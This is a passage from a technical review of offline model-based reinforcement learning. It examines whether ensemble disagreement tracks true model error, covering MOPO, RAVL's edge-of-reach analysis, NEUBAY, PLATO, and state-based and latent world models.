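| MOPO | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement penalty | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True-error penalty | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |
| No penalty | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| MBPO | 5,598 | 1,022 | 2,971 | 14 |
| MBPO, no ensemble | 2,247 | 500 | −69 | −720 |

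MOPO needed some penalty on the Ant task, where the policy had to go beyond the data. On the half-cheetah's mixed data, it did as well without a penalty as with one, although Yu and colleagues conclude that both penalties were significantly better than none. Removing the ensemble from MBPO more than halved its return on both D4RL datasets, which fits the earlier finding that an ensemble helps even when the algorithm never measures how much the ensemble's models disagree.

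Penalising disagreement instead of predicted noise made no difference on the D4RL data and lowered the return by about 11% on the changed goals. That drop is modest given the wide spread across six runs. The jumping results are especially noisy. On that task, MOPO without a penalty had a standard deviation of 5,625 and an average return almost 4,000 below that of MBPO, which has no penalty either.

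Basing MOPO's penalty on the model's true error instead of an estimate raised the return by 9% on one task and lowered it by 5% on the other. If poor error estimates had been MOPO's main weakness, using the true error should have produced a larger gain.

### Why a perfect model breaks them

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that model error was never the main problem on these benchmarks. They replaced the learned model with the simulator and kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. With no model error and no noise, every method's penalty is zero. On five of nine D4RL datasets, scores were 84% to 95% lower than those of MOBILE, a strong 2023 method that uses a learned ensemble and an uncertainty penalty. Under the view behind MOPO and MOReL, using the simulator should have been the ideal case.

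Short rollouts cause the failure. Suppose an agent moves along a line by at most 1 unit per step, the dataset covers positions 0 to 10, and every imagined rollout lasts five steps.

1. A rollout that starts at 10 and keeps moving right ends at 15. No rollout can get past 14 in four steps, so position 15 only ever appears as the last state.
2. The Q-function trains on the transition from 14 to 15, whose value target is r + γQ(15, a′). No transition starts at 15, so training never corrects Q(15, a′).
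3. The network still outputs a number for position 15. Suppose it is 20, when the correct value is 0. With γ = 0.99 and no rewards on the way, the target at 14 is 19.8, and further updates carry the error back to position 10, where it is still 19.0.
4. The policy moves towards high Q-values, so it heads for 15, and more rollouts end there.
5. The same network covers 14 and 15, so raising its output at 14 tends to raise it at 15 as well. This raises the target at 14 again, and the values can grow without limit.

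Position 13 does not have this problem. A rollout from 8 may end there, but a rollout from 10 passes through it on the third step, so some transitions start at 13 and correct its value. Sims and colleagues use the term edge-of-reach for states, like position 15, that a rollout can reach only on its last step. An online agent would eventually visit 15 in the real environment and start new rollouts from there. An offline agent cannot, which is another way a fixed dataset makes matters worse. Feinberg and colleagues reported a milder version of the problem in 2018. Even with a perfect model, value expansion got worse beyond a certain rollout length unless the Q-function was also trained on imagined states.

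Sims and colleagues tested this explanation in a small experiment where an agent moved around a plane. Its rollouts lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The agent's Q-values grew without limit, and it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge. When the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, which were 0.4% of the states sampled, the agent learned the task.

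The evidence on D4RL is less direct but still strong. Without a penalty, Q-values on the walker exceeded 10¹⁰ even with a learned model. With γ = 0.99, a value that large would require a reward of about 10⁸ at every step, but the rewards the agent collected in the model were below 10 and no higher than the real ones. Exaggerated rewards in the model therefore can't explain the large Q-values.

### Caution about values instead of dynamics

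The proposed remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains an ensemble of Q-functions, usually ten, instead of penalizing the dynamics. Each value target uses the lowest of their estimates at the next state, and a term in the loss keeps the Q-functions different from one another. If transitions start from a state, training brings the estimates there closer together, so the minimum is close to the average. No transitions start from an edge-of-reach state, so the estimates stay spread out and the minimum is low, which discourages the policy from going there. In the line example, if the ten estimates for position 15 were scattered between −20 and 20, the target would be near −20 instead of 20.

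The table shows D4RL scores for MOBILE and RAVL with a learned model and with the simulator. MOBILE's penalty is zero with the simulator, so any method that differs from MOBILE only in its penalty would have the same simulator scores.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned | MOBILE, simulator | RAVL, learned | RAVL, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
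| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

RAVL worked in every case, and with a learned model it nearly matched MOBILE without measuring uncertainty about the dynamics. Sims and colleagues conclude that the earlier penalties had been solving the edge-of-reach problem by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where model uncertainty is also high, so penalizing uncertainty also keeps the policy away from edge-of-reach states. This would also explain why knowing the model's exact error helped MOPO so little.

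The gains of MOPO and its successors on D4RL are therefore poor evidence that their uncertainty estimates were accurate. A crude penalty that grew with distance from the data might have worked about as well. But the two problems are only moderately linked. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's Q-functions was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets, so neither explains most of the variation in the other.

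The test with the simulator is somewhat artificial, since nobody with a perfect model would limit rollouts to five steps, but it shows that better models can make these methods worse if the rollout length stays the same. The result doesn't apply directly to MOReL as Kidambi and colleagues ran it, although Sims and colleagues list MOReL among the affected methods. MOReL's long rollouts leave few states out of reach, and the HALT state has a fixed, known value, so a halted rollout needs no estimate from an untrained part of the Q-function.

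Sims and colleagues describe the models for the main D4RL tasks as highly accurate, but they expect model error and the edge-of-reach problem to occur together elsewhere. On tasks with camera images, where they use a latent model, they kept a penalty on model disagreement alongside RAVL because it improved performance.

### Longer rollouts without a penalty

If short rollouts cause the problem, longer ones should reduce it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty and rolls the model out for 64 to 512 steps. An error of 20 in the final Q-value adds 19.0 to the first state's target after five steps, but only 1.5 after 256. The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, uses disagreement between the members' means only to cut a rollout short, as MACURA does online. The threshold is a high percentile of the disagreement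 on the dataset. Each rollout follows one randomly chosen member, as in TS-infinity.

NEUBAY also treats uncertainty as something the agent can resolve after training. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. The dataset contains only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble members' predictions differ about ten times more for the second, so an agent with a large enough penalty always plays the first, even if the second pays out every time. NEUBAY instead trains a policy with memory across all the members' predictions. On the real machines, this policy tries the second one briefly and then settles on the better of the two. It loses a little reward when the second machine is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

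Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY did about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or mediocre but fairly varied. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values, which supports the edge-of-reach explanation. NEUBAY is useful only if the agent can safely experiment after deployment, so a hospital might well prefer the penalty.

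*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) addresses the trade-off between short and long rollouts in value expansion. Its policy chooses several actions at once, so a long rollout needs fewer model predictions.

### Penalties and weights in recent methods

Many recent methods keep the penalty and adapt it to new settings. *MOBODY* (2025) learns from data recorded under different dynamics and subtracts from the reward an uncertainty term calculated from seven models. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with games between several players and measures uncertainty as the largest gap between any two ensemble members' predictions. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* trains a set of policies with different levels of caution instead of committing to a single λ, and chooses among them according to the state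 once the agent can collect new data.

*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (PLATO; Jeong, Shin and colleagues, October 2026) uses disagreement as a weight instead of a penalty. It trains one policy on fixed datasets from a family of related tasks, such as walking with different body weights. A separate network summarises a few transitions from a task as a vector, the task code, which identifies the task for the policy. A task outside the training range, such as a much heavier body, produces a code that the policy was not trained on.

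PLATO therefore invents such tasks during training. It moves each task code away from the centre of the training codes and runs a rollout of two to five steps there, using the average prediction of ten bootstrapped networks. The disagreement u is the variance of the members' predictions, averaged over the state variables and the reward. Each imagined step then counts towards the policy update with weight

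w = 1/(1 + λu)

With λ = 1, the two actions in the earlier example would have weights of 0.91 and 0.33. The weight reduces an uncertain step's influence on the policy without changing its estimated value.

The Q-function trains only on real transitions. Jeong and colleagues prove that mixing imagined transitions into its value targets can, in the worst case, add an error proportional to the model's error. Leaving out imagined transitions also prevents the edge-of-reach loop, because no target depends on the end of an imagined rollout. But the policy still maximises Q-values at imagined task codes on which the Q-function has never trained, so it could exploit the Q-function's errors there.

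PLATO had the highest average return outside the training range on all eight simulated task families, with five runs each. The margin was large on the walker with altered friction (649 versus 454 for the best alternative) and negligible on the hopper with altered friction (369 versus 366). Setting all the weights to 1 lowered returns on all six families where Jeong and colleagues tried it, as did adding imagined transitions to the Q-function's training.

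It is unclear how the weight achieves this. On the hopper with altered friction, disagreement averaged 0.000067 on training tasks and 0.00088 on tasks outside the training range, a thirteenfold difference. With λ = 5, the setting for that task, the weights are 0.9997 and 0.996, which would barely change the training. These measurements used each task's recorded data, and disagreement may be much larger in imagined rollouts. If it is not, the gain from the weights may partly be chance variation between runs.

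Disagreement tended to be higher on more difficult tasks. Jeong and colleagues measured how far an agent trained without imagined tasks fell short of an expert on each of 30 Ant tasks that differed in walking direction. This shortfall had a rank correlation of 0.55 with disagreement and a correlation of −0.02 with the distance of a task's code from the centre of the training codes, so disagreement was the better indicator of difficulty.

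## Does disagreement track the real error of a state-based model?

On PLATO's Ant tasks, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.55 with difficulty. That is good enough for some uses of disagreement and too weak for others, because different algorithms need it to have different properties:

- Disagreement should rank errors correctly, so that it is higher where the model is more wrong. A cut-off such as MACURA's depends mainly on this, because it compares each imagined step with steps from familiar states.
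- It should have the right scale, so that a spread of 0.1 between members goes with errors of about 0.1. PETS depends on this, because disagreement determines how far its particles spread. A reward penalty depends on it less, because tuning the penalty weight λ corrects any constant factor.
- It should rise in states unlike the training data, where an offline agent most needs a warning.
- It should shrink as relevant data accumulate. Otherwise a policy would keep avoiding states that the model has learned to predict.

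Simulated robots are a good place to check these properties, because the simulator can supply the true next state for any state and action.

### Comparing the penalties with true errors

Lu and colleagues trained ensembles on the D4RL datasets for the half-cheetah and the hopper and tested six penalty formulas in two ways. In the transfer test, they measured the model's squared error on datasets that other policies had collected. In the harder exploitation test, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real returns. They then loaded the imagined states from these policies' rollouts into the simulator, applied the same actions, and compared the simulator's next states with the model's.

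The table shows the rank correlation between five of the penalties and the squared error, averaged over datasets and 12 random seeds. The correlation is 1 if the penalty puts all the errors in the right order and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, transfer | Half-cheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
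| Largest pairwise distance (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Square root of total variance | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-probabilities | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| One member against the rest (M2AC) | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three penalties rank errors usefully, and the total variance does slightly better than the other two. The drop on the half-cheetah shows that errors are harder to detect when policies exploit the model. If the data were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.82 would mean that the penalty orders two random steps correctly about 81% of the time, compared with about 72% at 0.61.

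These three penalties tracked the size of errors less well than their order. The linear correlation with error was between 0.52 and 0.64 for the square root of the total variance, and only 0.41 for MOPO's penalty on the hopper's transfer test.

Both weak penalties depend on the details of the members' predicted distributions, which Lu and colleagues advise against relying on. They suggest that M2AC's measure fails here because it was designed for online learning, with much less data. They didn't test MACURA's pairwise divergence, which also depends on the predicted noise.

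The results also help explain why MOPO's penalty works even though it ignores the members' means. These simulators are deterministic, so any noise a member predicts comes from errors in the model. Lu and colleagues did not test environments with real randomness.

### Errors arrive in spikes

Lu and colleagues found that the error grew on average over an imagined rollout, but in a single rollout it usually stayed low, jumped for a few steps, and often fell again. They therefore also tested how well each penalty detected these spikes. With spikes defined as the largest 10% of errors, the square root of the total variance was higher on a random spike step than on a random ordinary step 90% of the time.

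For the largest 1% of errors, this figure was 93%. The average precision, which is the share of flagged steps that are real spikes averaged over possible cut-offs, was 0.25. Random flagging would give 0.01, so the penalty helps a lot, but spikes are so rare that about three quarters of the steps it flags are false alarms. An algorithm that ends a rollout at every flag would discard many good predictions. Lu and colleagues suggest penalising flagged steps and letting the rollout continue.

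The penalties were worse at detecting states far from the data than at detecting model error. When Lu and colleagues replaced the model's error with the distance to the nearest recorded state and action, the 90% figure fell to 79%. In one hopper rollout, the model made a large error in a state that closely resembled the data, and later predicted accurately in states that did not. A weak link with distance isn't necessarily a fault, since a penalty on distance alone would keep the agent away from new states that the model predicts well. Lu and colleagues think access to such states may be one reason model-based methods succeed offline.

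### More members, longer rollouts and larger penalties

As the ensemble grew, the total variance changed much less than MOPO's and MOReL's penalties, which take a maximum over members. But adding members did not reliably improve the ranking. The correlation with the true error rose or fell depending on the task, dataset and penalty. On some datasets the rank correlation improved while the linear correlation got worse.

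Based on these findings, Lu and colleagues changed MOPO to use ten ensemble members, the square root of the total variance as the penalty, and rollouts of 20 steps, where MOPO had used at most five. A tuning rule adjusted λ during training until the average penalty was 1, which removes any constant error in the penalty's scale. With these same settings on all 12 D4RL datasets, the average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with settings chosen separately for each dataset.

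An automated search over the penalty, its weight λ, the rollout length and the ensemble size raised the average to 65.2 and improved on MOPO by a statistically significant margin on nine datasets. The best settings varied widely, with rollouts of 5 to 47 steps, ensembles of 6 to 13 members, and λ from 0.21 to 39. The selected penalty was a form of total variance on nine datasets, MOPO's on three, and MOReL's on none.

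These gains don't show that better error estimates produced better policies. The search took about 200 hours of computing per dataset and compared settings by how well the resulting policies performed, which isn't possible in a real offline problem. Longer rollouts could also have helped even if the penalty had been no more accurate, because they reduce the edge-of-reach problem, which Sims and colleagues described only later.

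### Errors that all members share

Disagreement cannot detect an error that every member makes. Suppose the true value is f and member i predicts μᵢ = f + b + eᵢ, where b is an error common to all members and eᵢ is the member's own error. The variance of the members' means is

(1/B) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)² = (1/B) Σ (eᵢ − ē)²

An error b shared by all members cancels out of their disagreement but remains in the squared error of their average prediction, (b + ē)², where ē is the mean of the members' own errors. With five members whose own errors are independent and have variance d, the expected disagreement is 0.8d and the expected squared error is b² + 0.2d. If d = 0.025 and there is no shared error, disagreement averages 0.02 and the squared error averages 0.005, so disagreement overstates the error. If b = 0.5, disagreement still averages 0.02 but the squared error averages 0.255. The two are equal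 on average only when b² = 0.6d.

Ensemble members can share an error because they train on the same noisy data, use the same regularisation, or are too small to represent the dynamics. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) studied the third cause in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*. They first trained ensembles on 5,000 points from the curve y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x. Networks with three hidden layers fitted the curve, and their disagreement was low inside the training range and high outside it. Networks with one hidden layer missed parts of the curve, and their disagreement did not reveal where.

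A learned variance did reveal the error, because training moves the variance towards the average squared error, whatever its cause. For example, a network that can represent only the straight line y = x models the sin x term in y = x + sin x as noise that varies with x.

Abbas and colleagues then ran experiments on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the agent must swing up. They added value expansion to DQN (Deep Q-Network), a model-free algorithm, using models with 128, 64, 16 or 4 hidden units. The larger models could speed up learning, while the smallest severely harmed it.

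To prevent this damage, they weighted each rollout length in proportion to exp(−σ²/τ), where σ² is the learned variance summed over the rollout and τ = 0.1. If the summed variances were 0.05, 0.15 and 0.4 for one, two and three steps, the weights would be 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. With this weighting, even agents using models of 4 and 16 units learned faster than DQN and reached the same final performance, averaged over 30 runs.

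Abbas and colleagues repeated the experiment using the variance between members instead of the learned variance. It worked about as well early in training, but performance consistently collapsed later, presumably because the members had converged on similar wrong predictions. Disagreement shrank as data accumulated, without a matching drop in error.

They also measured how well each signal tracked the true squared error, using 20 networks with four hidden units each. During training, the error's correlation with disagreement weakened, while its correlation with the learned variance grew stronger. The sum of disagreement and learned variance correlated best with the error throughout.

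This is a reason to prefer the total variance in a penalty. Jiménez and colleagues objected that a shared error ends up in the predicted noise. That is a serious problem for an agent trying to identify what it could learn from more data, but an agent that only has to avoid bad predictions does not need to know their cause. In the earlier example, where the true change in angular velocity was 1.5 and every member predicted about 1.0, disagreement was 0.02 and the learned variance was 0.26. Their sum, 0.28, is close to the average squared error of 0.26.

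The learned variance can provide this protection only near the training data, since nothing constrains it elsewhere. Capacity probably also matters less in practice than in this experiment, because dynamics ensembles usually have hundreds of units per layer.

### How noisy is a variance from five members?

Even without shared error, five members give a rough estimate of their own spread. If the members' predictions are independent draws from a Gaussian, a variance estimated from B of them has a relative standard deviation of

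√(2/(B − 1))

For independent Gaussian predictions, the relative standard error of the ensemble variance is 0.71 with five members, 0.58 with seven, 0.47 with ten and 0.32 with twenty. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 201 members. With five members, the estimate falls below 18% of the true variance one time in twenty, and above 237% equally often.

This noise limits how well disagreement can rank errors. Suppose the true variance between networks is twice as high in one state as in another. Five members will disagree more in the lower-variance state 26% of the time, and twenty members about 7% of the time. If the true variances differ by a factor of ten, the rate for five members falls to 2%, so a small ensemble can detect large differences but not small ones. Summing the disagreement over several state variables reduces the noise, though by less than it would if the variables' errors were unrelated.

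The noise also doesn't average out over time. Once training has fixed the members' weights, the same state always gives the same disagreement, so if the members happen to agree in a region that none of them has learned, they will keep agreeing there. A policy trained with a disagreement penalty would learn to exploit such regions, as it does any other error in its favour.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, describes similar problems with deep ensembles. Highly correlated members produce a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is wrong, and the estimated variance is unstable when there are few members.

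### A walking robot with the right ranking and the wrong scale

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, November 2026) is one of the most detailed recent tests. It examines RWM-U, a model that predicts the joint positions, velocities and other measurements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. RWM-U has five members and subtracts their disagreement from the reward. The members share one large recurrent network and differ only in their small output layers, so any two have 89% of their parameters in common.

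On the released model, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error over 100 imagined steps. Errors grow during a rollout, so a count of steps would also rank them fairly well, but disagreement did better than the count at every horizon from eight steps on. On short stretches of data, it also did better than the size of the model's predicted change, another signal that needs no extra computation.

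The predicted standard deviations were far too small. Singh checked how often the true value lay within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction, which should happen 68% of the time if the errors are Gaussian. It happened 16% of the time after one step and 4.6% of the time after 100 steps. To reach 68%, the standard deviations would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger at 100.

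One reason the gap widens is that RWM-U's released code feeds the average prediction back to all the members at every step. In the earlier random walk, the five members would then start each step from the same point, so the standard deviation of their predictions would never exceed the 0.14 that arises in a single step. If the true drift were 1.2, however, the error would reach 2.0 after ten steps. When Singh let each member follow its own predictions, as in TS-infinity, the share of true values within one standard deviation after 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

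The shared network is another reason, because the members can disagree only about what its output does not determine. Singh also trained smaller versions of the model with and without a shared network, and the table compares them. In the last column, every member follows its own predictions. A ratio of 1 in the third column would mean that the spread accounts for the whole error.

| Ensemble | Test trajectories | Squared error divided by what the spread implies, one step | True values within one standard deviation, 100 steps |
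|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, five members | 20 | 174 | 33% |
| Shared network, five members | 4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Separate networks, five members | 4 | 2.6 | 60% |
| Shared network, five members | 20 | not measured | 42% |
| Separate networks, three members | 20 | not measured | 48% |

Separate networks came closest, but even their spread was too small at one step. They also have 3.5 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

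A learned variance could have accounted for some of the missing error, but it collapsed towards zero in this model. The code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and minimises the sample's squared error, which on average equals (μ − s′)² + σ². This is smallest when σ = 0, however noisy the data are. PETS's Gaussian loss does not have this problem.

The wrong scale matters less for a reward penalty, which concerns the error of a single step and has a weight that can correct for a constant factor of 6.6. A planner that relies on the spread to predict where the robot will be after 100 steps would be badly overconfident. Multiplying the spread by a separate factor at each horizon brought the share of true values within one standard deviation close to 68% for the released model. Large errors were still too common, with 84% of true values within two standard deviations after 100 steps instead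 of 95%. The correction often failed on recordings that a model had never seen.

The ranking result is good evidence that disagreement tracks error in familiar conditions. *Biased Dreams* (2026) states the usual condition for state-based models, that agreement between members indicates a reliable model if the networks have enough capacity. Singh's data fit that case well, since they come from one robot with one gait on flat ground. But the released model may have been trained on the same recordings, and Singh trained no policy. The ranking might be weaker for a policy that exploits the model's errors, as it was on the half-cheetah in the exploitation test.

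### Can one network replace the ensemble?

If much of the useful signal comes from the learned variance, a single network with an accurate variance might be enough. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) tested this on the hopper in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their autoregressive model predicts the state variables one at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so it can learn, for example, that the thigh's angle and the torso's height depend on each other. The usual Gaussian output treats them as independent given the current state and action.

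They tested three kinds of model in MOPO: the autoregressive model, a single ordinary network and an ensemble of ordinary networks. For the autoregressive model and the single network, the penalty was the model's own predicted standard deviation. For the ensemble, they chose the best of three penalties. The calibration error in the table measures how far the true next states depart from the predicted distribution in a one-step test, where 0 is perfect. The scores are on the D4RL scale and are averages over three runs.

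| Hopper dataset | Calibration error: ensemble | Single network | Autoregressive | Score: ensemble | Single network | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.217 | 0.146 | 0.134 | 32.0 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| Medium | 0.233 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 14.1 | 33.1 | 67.0 |
| Mixed | 0.190 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 70.6 |
| Medium-expert | 0.227 | not tested | 0.059 | 32.1 | not tested | 64.2 |

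The autoregressive model had the lowest calibration error on every dataset and at least doubled the ensemble's score on three of the four. The ensemble's predicted range was too wide. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's variance was already about right, so adding the disagreement between members made the total too large. Singh found the opposite, but RWM-U's spread contains only disagreement, while this ensemble's also includes the learned variance. This ensemble was also tested on data from the same policies as its training data.

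The autoregressive model's accuracy fell sharply over ten-step rollouts, where it was less accurate than the ensemble on two of the four datasets and more accurate on the other two. Benechehab and colleagues suspect that the agent still did well because its Q-function learns from single steps.

The comparison probably understates what ensembles can do. The ensemble scored 14.1 on the medium dataset, but Lu and colleagues reached 69.3 on an older version of that dataset by tuning a MOPO ensemble. Benechehab and colleagues also chose each run's best policy by its real return, and note that some differences depend on a few lucky runs. The experiment covers only one robot, so it shows that an ensemble isn't always needed to estimate one-step error, but not that a single network is generally better. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats deep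 ensembles as the standard to beat, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds an ensemble from one trained network. It randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer to keep the network's output on training data almost the same. Each random change gives a new member, and the members can differ only on inputs where the refit no longer corrects for the change.

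Quint trained dynamics models on expert behaviour in 11 MuJoCo environments and tested them on random actions. The new method had the best average rank of six methods on the rank correlation between uncertainty and error (1.64), but its lead over deep ensembles (2.27) was not statistically significant. Deep ensembles did better than the other four methods, which is further evidence that they rank errors fairly well even under a large change in behaviour. The new method's clearest advantage is that a 50-member ensemble took about 47 to 62 times less compute to build. It still needs one prediction per member when in use, and its members inherit any error that the original network makes on familiar data.

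Neither method guarantees higher uncertainty farther from the data. In a separate test on the humanoid, Quint's method gave a random-action step higher uncertainty than an expert step only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Training the members to differ

Another approach keeps the ensemble and trains its members to be more diverse. *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Kaur, 2025) addresses the concern that separately trained networks, especially large ones, can end up with nearly the same predictions. Its method, ERGD, trains the members together. Each member moves in a direction that improves the fit of members similar to it, and a second term pushes similar members apart. This push weakens over the course of training.

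Kaur put ERGD and four related methods into PETS with five members. The table shows average rewards per episode, with the variation between runs.

| Training method | Cart-pole | Arm, pushing | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, trained separately | 195.7 ± 0.7 | −69.0 ± 1.0 | 5,394 ± 1,441 |
| SVGD | 197.3 ± 2.1 | −53.3 ± 1.3 | 3,600 ± 293 |
| kde-WGD | 196.9 ± 0.3 | −45.4 ± 3.2 | 5,179 ± 644 |
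| sse-WGD | 196.5 ± 1.0 | −50.8 ± 2.3 | 4,985 ± 808 |
| ERGD | 196.9 ± 0.5 | −49.5 ± 0.6 | 6,185 ± 908 |
| s-ERGD | 196.0 ± 0.6 | −62.1 ± 9.4 | 4,449 ± 441 |

All five methods beat the separately trained ensemble on the pushing task, and none made a real difference on cart-pole. On the half-cheetah, only ERGD scored higher than the ordinary ensemble, and its 15% lead is smaller than the variation between runs. The cart-pole results average three runs and the others only two, so the ranking of the methods could easily change. Kaur measured only reward on these tasks, so the gain on the pushing task could come from more accurate average predictions.

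## Does disagreement still work in latent world models?

In state-based models, disagreement usually ranked errors usefully, although its scale was often wrong. Agents that learn from camera images usually use latent models, which predict learned features instead of positions and velocities. Studies from 2026 found that disagreement still ranks one-step errors in these models when the situation resembles the training data. The ranking weakens over long rollouts, and disagreement gave no warning in two experiments where a surface became slippery.

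### How an ensemble is added to a latent model

A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of them irrelevant to how a robot will move. A latent model uses an encoder network to compress the image into a shorter list of features, the latent state, and predicts how those features will change. The Dreamer family of agents uses a prominent design called the recurrent state space model (RSSM). In the version that *Biased Dreams* examined, the latent state has 230 numbers, of which 200 are a memory of earlier steps and 30 are a random draw from a Gaussian.

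When a camera image is available, one network in the RSSM infers the random part of the latent state from it. During an imagined rollout there is no image, so another network, the transition model, predicts the random part from the previous state and the action. Training brings the two networks' results closer together, and also requires the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image and the reward. Dreamer then trains its policy on imagined rollouts.

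A single transition model gives no measure of disagreement, so Plan2Explore (2020) added several small networks that each learn to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. It rewards the agent for reaching states where these predictions disagree, so that the agent collects data the model lacks. Later methods use the same signal for caution, by penalising uncertain imagined steps or rejecting actions with uncertain outcomes.

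In PETS and MBPO, the members' predictions form the rollout. With an RSSM, the transition model generates the rollout, and the small networks are used only to measure disagreement at the states it passes through. Their disagreement indicates whether the data determine the next step from a given latent state, but not whether that latent state still matches the real environment. Suppose the imagined pendulum is upright while the real one, after the same pushes, has fallen. If the data contain many upright pendulums, the networks all predict nearly the same next step, so disagreement is close to zero even though the pendulum's angle is wrong by half a turn.

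### Rollouts that return to familiar states

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, from the Aachen group that developed MACURA and Infoprop, found that RSSM rollouts tend to drift in this way. They trained agents from images on four DeepMind Control Suite tasks (cart-pole, cheetah, hopper and walker), with five runs of a million steps on each. They measured disagreement among five small networks using MACURA's pairwise divergence. They also trained a decoder to recover the robot's physical state from the latent state, which barely affected the agents' performance. This let them run the imagined actions in the simulator and compare the imagined body positions with the real ones.

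The rollouts lasted 50 steps, of which the first three used real images. Some started from a state typical of the agent's experience, and others from physically possible but unlikely states, such as a cheetah tripping over its front leg, a hopper in free fall or a walker lying on its back. Cart-pole had no unlikely start because the researchers assumed its data covered every state.

The error in the imagined body positions grew steadily from both typical and unlikely starts. Disagreement started high in the unlikely rollouts but quickly dropped to about the level of the typical ones, although the errors remained larger. An RSSM with categorical instead of Gaussian random variables gave similar results. The paper plots the position errors and the disagreement without summary numbers, so it supports the direction of the effect but not a precise size.

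To explain the drop, the researchers projected 1,000 rollouts per task onto a plane. Rollouts from unlikely states curved back towards familiar motion, as if the cheetah had recovered from its fall. They call this an attractor. When they ran the state-based ensemble from Infoprop on the half-cheetah, an unusual rollout instead became unstable and its uncertainty grew. The contrast is partly due to how they selected the examples, because they chose the state-based ones for having the highest and lowest predicted uncertainty but designed the unlikely latent starts by hand.

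The same drift makes the model too optimistic. Without new images, it predicted systematically higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions, but its predictions were accurate when it received a new image at every step. A trained agent spends much of its time in high-reward states, so a rollout that drifts toward familiar states predicts rewards that the simulator would not give. MBPO's less accurate state-based models tended to underestimate returns instead. The paper again shows the reward error at each step only as curves, and it does not report the total overestimate of the return.

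These results do not rule out every use of disagreement. It was high in the first steps after an unlikely start, so a rule such as MACURA's, which ends a rollout at the first uncertain step, might have stopped many of these rollouts before they drifted. A running total like Infoprop's would also retain that early disagreement. Neither would clearly help with typical starts, where errors grew although disagreement was low from the beginning. Berger and colleagues suspect the RSSM's architecture and suggest changing it instead of only improving the uncertainty estimate, but they leave a formal explanation to future work.

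### A block on a slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested DINO-WM, a different kind of latent model. Its image encoder is trained in advance and then frozen, so only the predictor learns from robot data. The encoder turns each image into 256 patches of 384 numbers each. In the task, Push-T, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target position. The predictor receives the last three frames, along with the action and the pusher's position and velocity for each frame. It outputs a single next state with no variance, so an ensemble is one of the few ways to add an uncertainty estimate.

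Khan and Šiljak trained three members, each on a bootstrapped subset of 4,000 episodes. They also trained a small separate network, the probe, to predict the block's position from the features, so they could measure errors in pixels. The image is 512 pixels wide, and the limbs of the T-shaped block are 30 pixels thick.

The ensemble was tested in two modes. In planning mode, it receives one real frame and then uses its own predictions as input, as a planner does. In monitoring mode, it predicts one step ahead from the last three real frames. A change in the floor can affect disagreement only in monitoring mode, because the inputs in planning mode are the same whether or not the floor changes.

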